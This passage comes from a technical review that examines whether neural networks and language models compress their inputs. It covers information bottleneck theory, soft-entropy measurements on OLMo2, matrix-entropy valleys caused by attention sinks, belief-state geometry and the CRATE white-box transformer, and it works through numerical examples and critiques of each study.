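The other reason is that deeper states are more complex, so the compressor learns probabilities that fit its training examples but transfer less well to new text. This could also explain why the simplest of three compressors did best. When the model was split after the sixth layer, the other two needed about 20% and 89% more bits to reach the same perplexity.

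The number of bits had an average correlation of 0.96 with the spread and 0.97 with the measure of complexity. This is weak evidence of a cause, because any two quantities that rise steadily with depth will correlate strongly. The ResNet 34 results are somewhat better evidence, since all three quantities fell with depth. A direct test would stop the layers from stretching their inputs and check whether the number of bits still rises. De Andrade and colleagues tried to train language models with such a limit, but the models did not learn the task well.

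## Does training make hidden states an optimal compression of the text?

Even if every prompt has its own hidden state, the compression claim could still hold approximately, because that state may represent some distinctions far more strongly than others. To judge whether a model compresses well, we need to define optimal compression.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed such a definition in 2000. Let X be the input, Y the target, and Z a representation that a model computes from X alone. The best representation minimises

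I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

where β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the target is worth. Suppose X is "dog", "cat", "red" or "blue" with equal probability, and Y is whether the word names an animal or a colour:

| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Objective at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| only the category | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 |
| nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

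Keeping only the category is best for any β above 1. By the data processing inequality, I(Y;Z) can't exceed I(X;Z), so each bit Z keeps about the input provides at most one bit about the target, and for most targets it provides less. If Y matched the category only 90% of the time, keeping the category would still take 1 bit but provide only 0.53 bits about Y, and no representation could provide more than 0.64 bits about Y per bit kept.

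Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that training a deep network solves this problem in two phases. I(Y;Z) rises in the fitting phase, and I(X;Z) falls in a much longer compression phase as the network discards unneeded information. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in 2017, in a small network that sorted 4,096 inputs into two classes. According to *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021), they considered the compression phase key to good performance on new data.

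### Did the networks compress anything?

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that I(X;Z) could not have fallen. For almost all weights, a network with a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh maps different inputs to different hidden vectors, much as a transformer does with prompts. I(X;Z) is therefore 12 bits throughout training if there are 4,096 equally likely inputs, and infinite if the inputs are continuous.

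Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had instead divided the range of each neuron's output into bins and computed the information in the bin numbers. Suppose two equally likely inputs give a neuron the values 1 and 1.5, which tanh turns into 0.76 and 0.91. These fall into different bins of width 0.1, so the bin number carries 1 bit about the input. If training triples the neuron's weights, the outputs become 0.995 and 0.9998. Both now fall into the last bin and the measured information is zero, although bins of width 0.001 would still separate them. With ReLU, the outputs would move apart, from 1 and 1.5 to 3 and 4.5.

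*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that Saxe and colleagues (2018) found compression in networks with saturating activation functions, which flatten out at both ends, such as tanh, but not in networks with linear ones. They did not see the two phases with ReLU either, but *Information Bottleneck* (2021) describes a later reply in which a ReLU network showed both. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, also found compression without saturating functions, though the amount varied widely with the starting weights. Only compression in the last layer was associated with better performance on new data.

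To make I(X;Z) meaningful, Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every neuron's output. Inputs whose hidden vectors lie closer together than the noise then become hard to tell apart, so I(X;Z) can actually fall. The noise hardly affected performance on a test of handwritten digits, where networks averaged about 50 errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05.

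In the noisy version of the 2017 network, the information rose as the hidden vectors spread out, then fell when vectors of the same class formed clusters. Constraining the weights to keep the neurons from saturating removed both the clusters and the compression. Accuracy was 98% with the constraint and 97% without it. This is only one comparison, but it counts against the idea that networks need compression to generalise. A linear network also compressed, so saturation is not the only cause of compression.

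Whether I(X;Z) falls during training also depends on the amount of noise. With a lot of noise, inputs of the same class are indistinguishable from the start, and the information mostly rises as the classes separate. A measured fall in I(X;Z) therefore reflects clustering at the resolution set by the chosen noise level.

Binning is of little use for measuring clustering in wide networks. In one network trained on images of digits, dividing each neuron's range into two bins gave nearly all 10,000 images a unique combination of bins, in every layer and throughout training. Hidden states with thousands of components would have the same problem, so measuring clustering in a language model requires a coarser method.

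### Following a language model through training

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues used a method called soft entropy, which looks only at the directions of hidden states:

1. Scale every hidden state to length 1 and draw 100 random directions for each layer.
2. Compute the cosine between a state and each direction, divide by a temperature ε, and apply softmax. This turns the state into 100 weights that sum to 1.
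3. Average the weights over all states and compute the entropy of the average, H(Z).
4. Do the same for each group of states that share a label x, such as the same current token, to get H(Z|X=x).

The estimated information is

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ_x P(x) H(Z|X=x)

divided by log 100, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and averaged over layers. Turning a state into weights is the same calculation as attention with 100 random keys. The temperature is about 1/√(2d ln 100) for d components, or 0.005 for 4,096. Dividing by ε gives the small cosines with random directions a standard deviation of about 3, enough for a few directions to get most of the weight.

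Ideally, X would be the whole preceding text and Y the whole following text, but nearly every long context occurs only once, so Conklin and colleagues use short sequences. X is the current token, or the last two, three or four tokens, and Y is the same number of tokens that follow. They include several following tokens because training also adjusts a hidden state to help with predictions at later positions. The estimates come from 10,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens.

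They applied the method to OLMo2, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the next token rose first. Information about the current token then fell while information about the next token held steady. This second phase began as the prediction error started to level off, as the two-phase theory predicts. With sequences of three or four tokens, both kinds of information fell in the second phase. Using 50 directions instead of 100, or different texts, did not change the overall pattern.

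The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase, then oscillated and slowly moved away from the supposed optimum. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress. Their results for Pythia complicate this conclusion, because the 1.4-billion-parameter version did compress while the 6.9-billion-parameter version was still expanding late in training. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model, so whether a model compresses may depend on the amount of training data as well as the model's size.

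They also compared 47 open models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following:

| Measure | Rank correlation with average performance |
|---|---|
| information about the current token | −0.38 |
| information about the next token | 0.08 (not significant) |
| next-token information divided by current-token information | 0.52 |
| preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information is the estimated information between hidden states and a label for which of two answers people preferred. Its correlation of 0.76 is the strongest, but it is weak evidence about compression. The preferred answers in the dataset are often more correct, as Conklin and colleagues note, so models that can tell right answers from wrong ones should score well on both measures. The 47 models also come from only six families, so they are not independent cases.

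The ratio of 0.52 bears more directly on the compression claim. It predicted results in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in instruction following, where the correlation was 0.07. Preference information predicted instruction following better, with a correlation of 0.39.

### How close to optimal?

The conclusion that models become optimally compressed comes from comparing them with the line I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z). Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the true limit is generally lower, as in the example with the unreliable category. They could compute that limit only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, so a model's distance from the line does not measure how much it could improve.

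Hidden states can go beyond the line when the labels are short. Suppose a text alternates between two random words, such as "dog red dog red", so the next token always equals the one before the current token. A hidden state that keeps only that earlier token has no information about the current token but complete information about the next. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the state depends on more of the text than the label X includes.

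Rare sequences are another problem, because if a label occurs only once, its group contains a single hidden state, and H(Z|X=x) is just the entropy of that state's weights. If every sequence in the sample occurred only once, I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) would be equal, and any model would appear optimal. Longer sequences are more likely to occur only once, which could partly explain why the models came closer to the line with longer contexts. Conklin and colleagues attribute this trend to the training objective. They found that estimates for up to three tokens stabilized as the sample grew, but considered those for four tokens noisy.

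The method also misses much of the information in hidden states. With 100 directions, its estimate for each layer can be at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The highest value for the current token in any of the open models was 0.15 of that maximum, or about 1 bit. Identifying one of 50,000 tokens takes about 16 bits, and the inversion experiments on GPT-2 recovered tokens exactly from hidden states.

These results are compatible because the 100 weights capture the state only coarsely. Two prompts may have hidden states whose directions differ by a hundredth of a degree. An exact search can tell the prompts apart, but their 100 weights are almost identical. With enough data, the estimate is a lower bound on the information in the state. A fall in the estimate means that states with the same current token have become less tightly grouped in direction, but the token may still be recoverable.

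None of these objections explains the changes in the 7-billion-parameter model during training, since the method and the texts stayed the same at every checkpoint. The measurements are good evidence that training first increases and then reduces how strongly directions depend on the current token, but they don't establish that the result is an optimal compression.

### The valley in the middle layers

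Other researchers measure compression within a single text using matrix entropy. They stack the hidden states of all the tokens as the rows of a matrix with singular values σ_j, and compute

H = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j, with p_j = σ_j² / Σ_m σ_m²

For 1,024 hidden states of equal length, H is 10 bits if they are all at right angles to each other and 0 bits if they all point the same way.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that matrix entropy dips sharply in Pythia's middle layers. The dip was deeper in larger models and deepened during training. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba, a state-space model, had a flatter curve. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports a similar dip in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, with entropy starting high in the early layers, dropping and then rising.

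Skean and colleagues interpret the valley as a bottleneck where the model filters out noise and keeps useful features. In support of this interpretation, they found that hidden states from intermediate layers did better than those from the last layer on nearly all of 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts, with average gains of 2% to 16%. But they also found that the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts were only mildly compressed. The sharp drop appeared after the model added these outputs to the residual stream, so something already in the stream might be the cause.

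*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) traces the drop to the first token, which is usually the attention sink. In the middle layers, this token's hidden state develops massive activations, and its norm becomes hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of the other hidden states.

Their proof starts from the fact that multiplying a matrix by any vector of length 1 gives a vector no longer than σ_1, the largest singular value. Choosing the direction of the first token's state x_0 gives

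σ_1² ≥ M + αR

where M is the squared length of x_0, R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the other states, and α measures how closely those states align with x_0, from 0 to 1. With c = M/R, the largest direction has a share of at least p = (c + α)/(c + 1), and the entropy satisfies

H ≤ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(r − 1)

where r is the number of nonzero singular values.

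For a text of 1,024 tokens with c = 10⁴ and no alignment, p = 0.9999. The first state is then about 3,200 times as long as each of the others, if those have equal lengths. The terms with p and 1 − p add up to 0.0015 bits and the last term is 0.0010 bits, so the matrix entropy is at most 0.0025 bits out of a possible 10.

This tiny number says almost nothing about the other 1,023 tokens. If x_0 is at right angles to their states, the entropy splits exactly, as attention entropy does when one position is a sink:

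H = H(p, 1 − p) + (1 − p) H_rest

If H_rest, the matrix entropy of the other tokens alone, rose from 0 to 10 bits, H would rise only from 0.0015 to 0.0025. Lengthening one row of the matrix doesn't change the other rows, and layer normalisation rescales each state before the next layer processes it. If every text begins with the same start marker, x_0 is also the same for every text.

An intervention in LLaMA3 8B supports this explanation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token. That token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others. The entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink at the first token dropped from at least 85% to zero. They report the entropy in bits, but their plots show normalised entropy, so these values may be fractions of the maximum.

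In other models, such as Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations develop in several stages, and the compression disappears only after all of them are removed. Gemma 7B creates the same imbalance by shrinking the other tokens. In some models, sinks remain even after the entropy recovers, so massive activations are less closely linked to sinks than to entropy.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still regard the middle layers as a stage of useful compression. They found that linear probes for classification worked best between 25% and 75% of the way through the model, while next-token predictions kept improving to the end. But probes measure usable information, which can peak in the middle without compression. Repeating the probes after removing the massive activations would show whether the valley itself helps classification. Computing matrix entropy without the first token would show whether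 the remaining states also become less diverse.

### Few dimensions are not few bits

Matrix entropy can also overstate how many coordinates a curved arrangement needs, because it measures spread along straight directions. A circle spreads over two directions, but a single angle locates each point on it. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed locally. Many methods estimate it from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius doubles the count along a curve and quadruples it on a surface.

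In *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023) related intrinsic dimension to coding length, the number of bits needed to encode a text using a model's predictions (fewer for more predictable text). They ran collections of text, including film reviews, news and computer code, through three OPT models and took the hidden state of the last token in each sequence.

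These states had an intrinsic dimension on the order of 10, in spaces of 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions. Collections that were harder to predict tended to have a higher intrinsic dimension, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.66. The models also adapted more easily to collections with a low intrinsic dimension. For the largest model, intrinsic dimension had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the prediction error after further training.

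Cheng and colleagues compared 12 estimators and found the relation with only some of them, so the result depends on the method. It also comes from comparing different texts under fixed models, so it does not show that training reduced the dimension. A low dimension also does not imply that the states hold little information, since ten coordinates at 16 bits each can hold 160 bits.

### What a predictive code should keep

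The information bottleneck gives a rule for choosing a representation but does not specify its form. Probability theory does when the text is generated by a process with hidden states, which are distinct from the transformer's own hidden states. A reader who cannot see the process's current state can still assign a probability to each possible state, given the text so far. This set of probabilities is the belief state, and it contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future.

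Suppose a story switches between a dog scene and a cat scene. In the dog scene, each word is "woof" with probability 0.8 and "meow" with probability 0.2, and in the cat scene the probabilities are reversed. After each word, the scene changes with probability 0.1. If b is the probability of the dog scene, Bayes' rule updates it after a "woof" to

b′ = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))

and the possible change of scene turns this into 0.9b′ + 0.1(1 − b′). Starting from b = 0.5:

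| Words so far | Belief in the dog scene | Probability that "woof" is next |
|---|---|---|
| woof | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| woof woof | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| woof woof meow | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| meow woof woof | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The last two rows contain the same words in a different order, which matters because recent words give more information about the current scene. If two long stories led to the same belief, an optimal code could represent them identically, however different their words were. In terms of the information bottleneck, the belief state is the smallest representation that keeps all the information about the future.

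Predicting only the next token can require less information than predicting the rest of the sequence. For example, suppose two random bits are followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, so a code that kept only what the next prediction needs would drop the first bit and then be unable to predict the third.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for belief states in small transformers trained on text from processes with known hidden states. One process had three hidden states, so a belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the transformer's residual stream reproduced this fractal, although the transformer was trained only to predict the next token. For a process built from triples like the one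 above, they found the beliefs by combining the residual streams of several layers, because the last layer alone did not separate beliefs with the same next-token prediction.

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined how transformers compute beliefs. Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but attention combines all earlier tokens in parallel. The researchers found that the first attention layer approximates the belief under this constraint, and that later computation refines the approximation.

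These experiments show that small transformers represent the information an optimal code should keep. An optimal code must also discard everything else, and recovering the belief with a linear map doesn't test whether they do. Different histories almost always produce different hidden states in the transformer, even when they lead to the same belief. A test would need to measure how far apart these states are for histories with the same belief, relative to histories with different beliefs. Researchers cannot yet compute the beliefs for ordinary language because nobody knows the hidden states of the process that generates it.

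## Can attention be derived as a compression step?

We can start from a measure of compression and ask which network would improve it, instead of looking for compression in a trained model. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) did this in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* and arrived at something close to a transformer layer. The resulting network, which they call CRATE, is a "white box" in that each layer has a stated mathematical purpose.

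### The coding rate

Their measure is the coding rate, which estimates how many bits per vector it takes to store a set of vectors with an error of about ε. If the columns of Z are N vectors with d components each, the coding rate is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(Nε²)) ZZᵀ)

The formula treats the vectors as draws from a Gaussian with mean zero. The determinant measures the volume they spread over, so a direction takes more bits to encode the further the vectors spread along it, and none if they don't spread along it at all.

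For example, take the four vectors (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), with ε = 1, and push them towards the horizontal axis:

| Vectors | Coding rate |
|---|---|
| (±2, ±1) | 2.38 bits |
| (±2, ±0.5) | 1.88 bits |
| (±2, 0) | 1.58 bits |

A low coding rate is not enough by itself, because setting every vector to zero would bring it to 0. Yu and colleagues want the vectors to lie close to several low-dimensional subspaces while still filling the whole space between them. If the columns of U_k are p perpendicular unit vectors that span the k-th subspace, the coding rate relative to all the subspaces is

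R_c(Z) = Σ_k R(U_kᵀZ)

and the quantity to maximise, the sparse rate reduction, is

R(Z) − R_c(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

where ‖Z‖₀ counts the entries of Z that are not zero. Suppose the subspaces are the two coordinate axes and we have four vectors of length 1. If all four point along the diagonal, R is 0.79 and R_c is 0.58. With two vectors on each axis, R_c is the same but R rises to 1, so the difference doubles from 0.21 to 0.42.

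Unlike Tishby's information bottleneck, which scores a representation by the information it retains about one target, the sparse rate reduction is defined without a target, which suits models that have to serve many tasks.

### From a gradient step to attention

Each CRATE layer has two steps, and the first is meant to lower R_c by gradient descent. With natural logarithms, the gradient is

γ Σ_k U_k U_kᵀ Z (I + γG_k)⁻¹, with G_k = (U_kᵀZ)ᵀ(U_kᵀZ) and γ = p/(Nε²)

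G_k contains the dot product of every pair of tokens after projection onto subspace k. Dot products between tokens therefore come out of the objective by themselves, but inside a matrix inverse and without a softmax. Yu and colleagues make three changes to get from here to attention:

1. They replace the inverse with I − γG_k, the first two terms of a series. This is accurate only if γG_k is small.
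2. They replace G_k with softmax(G_k), so that each token draws mostly on tokens from its own subspace.
3. They replace Σ_k U_k U_kᵀ Z with Z, which is exact if the subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the space.

With step size κ, the update becomes

Z ← (1 − κγ)Z + κγ² Σ_k U_k U_kᵀ Z softmax(G_k)

Each subspace now acts as an attention head. U_kᵀ serves as the query, key and value projection at once, and U_k maps the result back to full width. The first term resembles a skip connection.

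The second change is the weakest point of the derivation. Yu and colleagues add softmax without deriving it, and although their reason is sensible, they don't bound the error this introduces. In the maximum-entropy argument, by contrast, softmax is the exact solution of the stated problem.

They also reach a similar formula from denoising. Suppose a single token x is a point on one of the subspaces plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The best estimate of the original point is approximately

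Σ_k w_k U_k U_kᵀ x, with w = softmax(|U_kᵀx|²/(2σ²))

For x = (1, 0.3) and σ = 0.3, with the two coordinate axes as the subspaces, the horizontal axis gets 99.4% of the weight, and the estimate is (0.99, 0.002). But this softmax assigns weights to subspaces, whereas the one in attention assigns them to tokens. Yu and colleagues regard the difference in how heads are combined as minor. But with only one token, attention's softmax always gives a weight of 1, so if the subspaces together span the space, their operator returns the token unchanged and removes no noise.

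### The sparsifying step

The second step takes the place of the feed-forward network. It is meant to reduce the number of nonzero entries while keeping R(Z) high. Yu and colleagues simplify this to finding a sparse list of non-negative strengths that reproduces each token from a learned dictionary D of d directions. If D is close to orthogonal, switching to these strengths hardly changes R. One step of a standard algorithm for this problem, known as ISTA, gives

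Z ← ReLU(Z + η Dᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ)

If D is the identity, the middle term vanishes, and the step subtracts ηλ from every entry and sets negative results to zero. With their default values, η = λ = 0.1, the vector (0.5, 0.005, −0.3) becomes (0.49, 0, 0). They acknowledge that they chose this formulation for its simplicity and good performance, not on rigorous grounds.

### Experiments with CRATE

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. They then ran 1,000 images through the small version and measured, at each layer, R_c after the attention step and the share of nonzero entries after the sparsifying step. Both fell through most of the network. An untrained network lowered them much less.

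These curves do not isolate the attention step, because the sparsifying step of one layer comes before the attention step of the next. Each layer also has its own learned subspaces, so a fall in R_c from one layer to the next may partly reflect a change in the subspaces.

The table compares CRATE with the vision transformer (ViT), which treats patches of an image as tokens. The last two columns give the accuracy after further training on two smaller datasets, one of everyday objects and one of pet breeds:

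| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 million | 66.7% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 71.5% | 81.8% | 88.5% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% | 82.7% | 85.3% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 72.4% | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% | 83.6% | 87.4% |

CRATE-Base comes close to a ViT of the same size, but CRATE-Large does slightly worse on ImageNet than a ViT with less than a tenth of its parameters. The gap is wider when the models learn from unlabelled images. In a longer version of the paper, subtitled *Compression Is All There Is?*, Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the learned features and reported 67.4% accuracy for CRATE-Base and 75.6% for a ViT of similar size.

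The CRATE models in the table also depart from the derivation by replacing the output matrices U_k with a freely learned matrix. CRATE-Base scored 70.8% with the learned matrix, but 63.3% with the U_k that the derivation prescribes.

### Does the attention step compress?

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found that the attention step raises R_c, although it was designed to lower it. They applied 12 such steps in a row to random vectors, with random subspaces at each step, and R_c increased at every step when computed before and after with the same subspaces.

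The cause is the factor 1 − κγ. It shrinks the tokens, and CRATE leaves it out, adding the attention output to the full Z. A small example shows how much this matters. Take two tokens, (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), a single subspace that fills the plane, and ε = κ = 1, so that γ is also 1:

| Stage | Tokens | Coding rate |
|---|---|---|
| before the step | (1, ±0.5) | 1.08 bits |
| after the step, with the factor | (1, ±0.12) | 0.81 bits |
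| after the step, without the factor | (2, ±0.62) | 2.00 bits |
| without the factor, then rescaled to the original length | (1.07, ±0.33) | 1.00 bits |

Attention moves both tokens towards their average in every case, but without the factor they also get longer, and the extra length adds more bits than the closer directions remove. The last row suggests a partial defence of CRATE. Its layers normalise the tokens before each step, and after rescaling, the coding rate in this example is slightly lower than at the start. Measuring R_c on normalised tokens in a trained network would show whether this happens in practice.

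Hu and colleagues then trained four variants on small images in 10 or 100 categories:

| Attention step | 10 categories | 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| prescribed output matrices | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| the same, with the attention output subtracted | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| transposed output matrix | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| freely learned output matrix | 86.7% | 62.4% |

Subtracting the attention output makes the step lower R_c, as intended, and improves accuracy. But the two most accurate variants have output matrices that the derivation does not justify, so variants more faithful to the objective are not necessarily more accurate.

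For whole layers, Hu and colleagues tracked the full objective with its sign reversed, λ‖Z‖₀ + R_c − R, which should fall from layer to layer. In untrained networks, it fell through roughly the first nine of 12 layers and then rose. All four variants showed this pattern, whether they added or subtracted the attention output, so the attention step probably doesn't cause it. Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU does, which is plausible given the sizes of the terms. For 196 random vectors of 384 components, as in their first experiment, R and R_c are roughly 700 and 1,000 in natural units. With their λ of 0.1, setting half of the entries to zero lowers the sparsity term by about 3,800, so the total may mostly reflect how many zeros the ReLU produces.

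Training then raised the total in nearly every layer of every variant. Hu and colleagues suggest that untrained layers compress too much and that training restores information the task needs. Yu and colleagues had found that training improved both R_c and sparsity, but they used a different dataset and did not measure R. These two results do not settle whether training helps CRATE optimize its own objective.

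The objective may still be useful for comparing networks. Among trained CRATE models of the same width, those with a lower total tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation error. The rank correlation was 0.45, the highest among the 23 measures tested. Adding the total to the training loss raised accuracy by 0.03 to 1.1 percentage points, with the smallest gains in the two best variants.

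Yu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their approximations were the simplest possible and that better ones might give better layers. This is a reasonable defence of the research programme, since a poor approximation does not refute the objective behind it. But the claim that CRATE's attention compresses depends on the approximation.

### Compressing all tokens through a few

Later designs keep the subspaces but change the steps. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) removes the feed-forward layers and proves a denoising guarantee for known subspaces, though in practice the network has to learn them. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls this network's image classification performance reasonable for such a minimal design.

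Comparing every pair of tokens takes a lot of computation, so Wen, Huang and Li (2025), in *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Attention*, compress a small set of m representatives and pass the changes on to all the tokens. This makes sense if the representatives have nearly the same coding rate as the full set in every subspace. In the first example, (2, 1) and (2, −1) alone have a coding rate of 2.38 bits, the same as all four vectors.

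Their layer first estimates the representatives by averaging groups of tokens, then refines these estimates by having the representatives attend to the tokens. The representatives then attend to each other, which is the compression step. Finally, the layer reuses the weights from the refinement step to send each representative's change back to the tokens it came from. For 4,096 tokens with 384 components and 64 representatives, this takes about 1.5 billion multiplications, compared with 14 billion for CRATE's attention.

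The choice of representatives also determines which kind of attention the layer resembles. If every token represents itself, the layer reduces to CRATE's attention. If the representatives are the tokens' principal directions, the layer resembles linear attention, which has no softmax.

The derivation assumes that the representatives match the coding rate of the full set, but the layer does not enforce this. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that their softmax approximation reverses the sign of the step, and they rely on a learned step size to compensate. If the step size can take either sign, the derivation no longer guarantees that the layer compresses.

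### From derived layers to ordinary transformers

The derivation shows that a compression objective can lead to a layer resembling attention. Other objectives can too, including the maximum-entropy problem and the energy of a Hopfield network, so such a layer does not imply a compression objective. CRATE learned its subspaces by minimising classification error, and its training loss did not include the coding rate.

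Ordinary transformers also lack the tied projections that the derivation requires. In CRATE, a head's score matrix is U_k U_kᵀ, which is symmetric, so every head scores tokens by their similarity. On the symmetry score of Saponati and colleagues, both a single CRATE head and the sum of all heads in a layer would score 1, whereas models such as Mistral 7B scored close to 0. Tied projections would also make each token's query equal to its key, apart from any rotation for position, but in Llama 3.1 8B queries and keys tend to point in opposite directions.

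Yu and colleagues nevertheless argue in the longer version that rate reduction combined with sparsity is the natural candidate for what large language models compress. Their text experiments use CRATE versions of BERT and GPT-2, so they test whether the derived layers can learn language but don't test whether ordinary language models follow the objective. Wen and colleagues did not experiment on language tasks because a union of linear subspaces may not suit every kind of data.

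The objective would need a new definition before it could be tested on an ordinary language model. Hu and colleagues point out that when queries, keys and values have separate matrices, the objective is not properly defined because it is unclear which subspaces to use. The plain coding rate R needs no subspaces, but the drop in matrix entropy in the middle layers of language models is not evidence that R falls there. Much of that drop is caused by the growth of the first token's hidden state, and if the other hidden states stay the same, this growth raises R.
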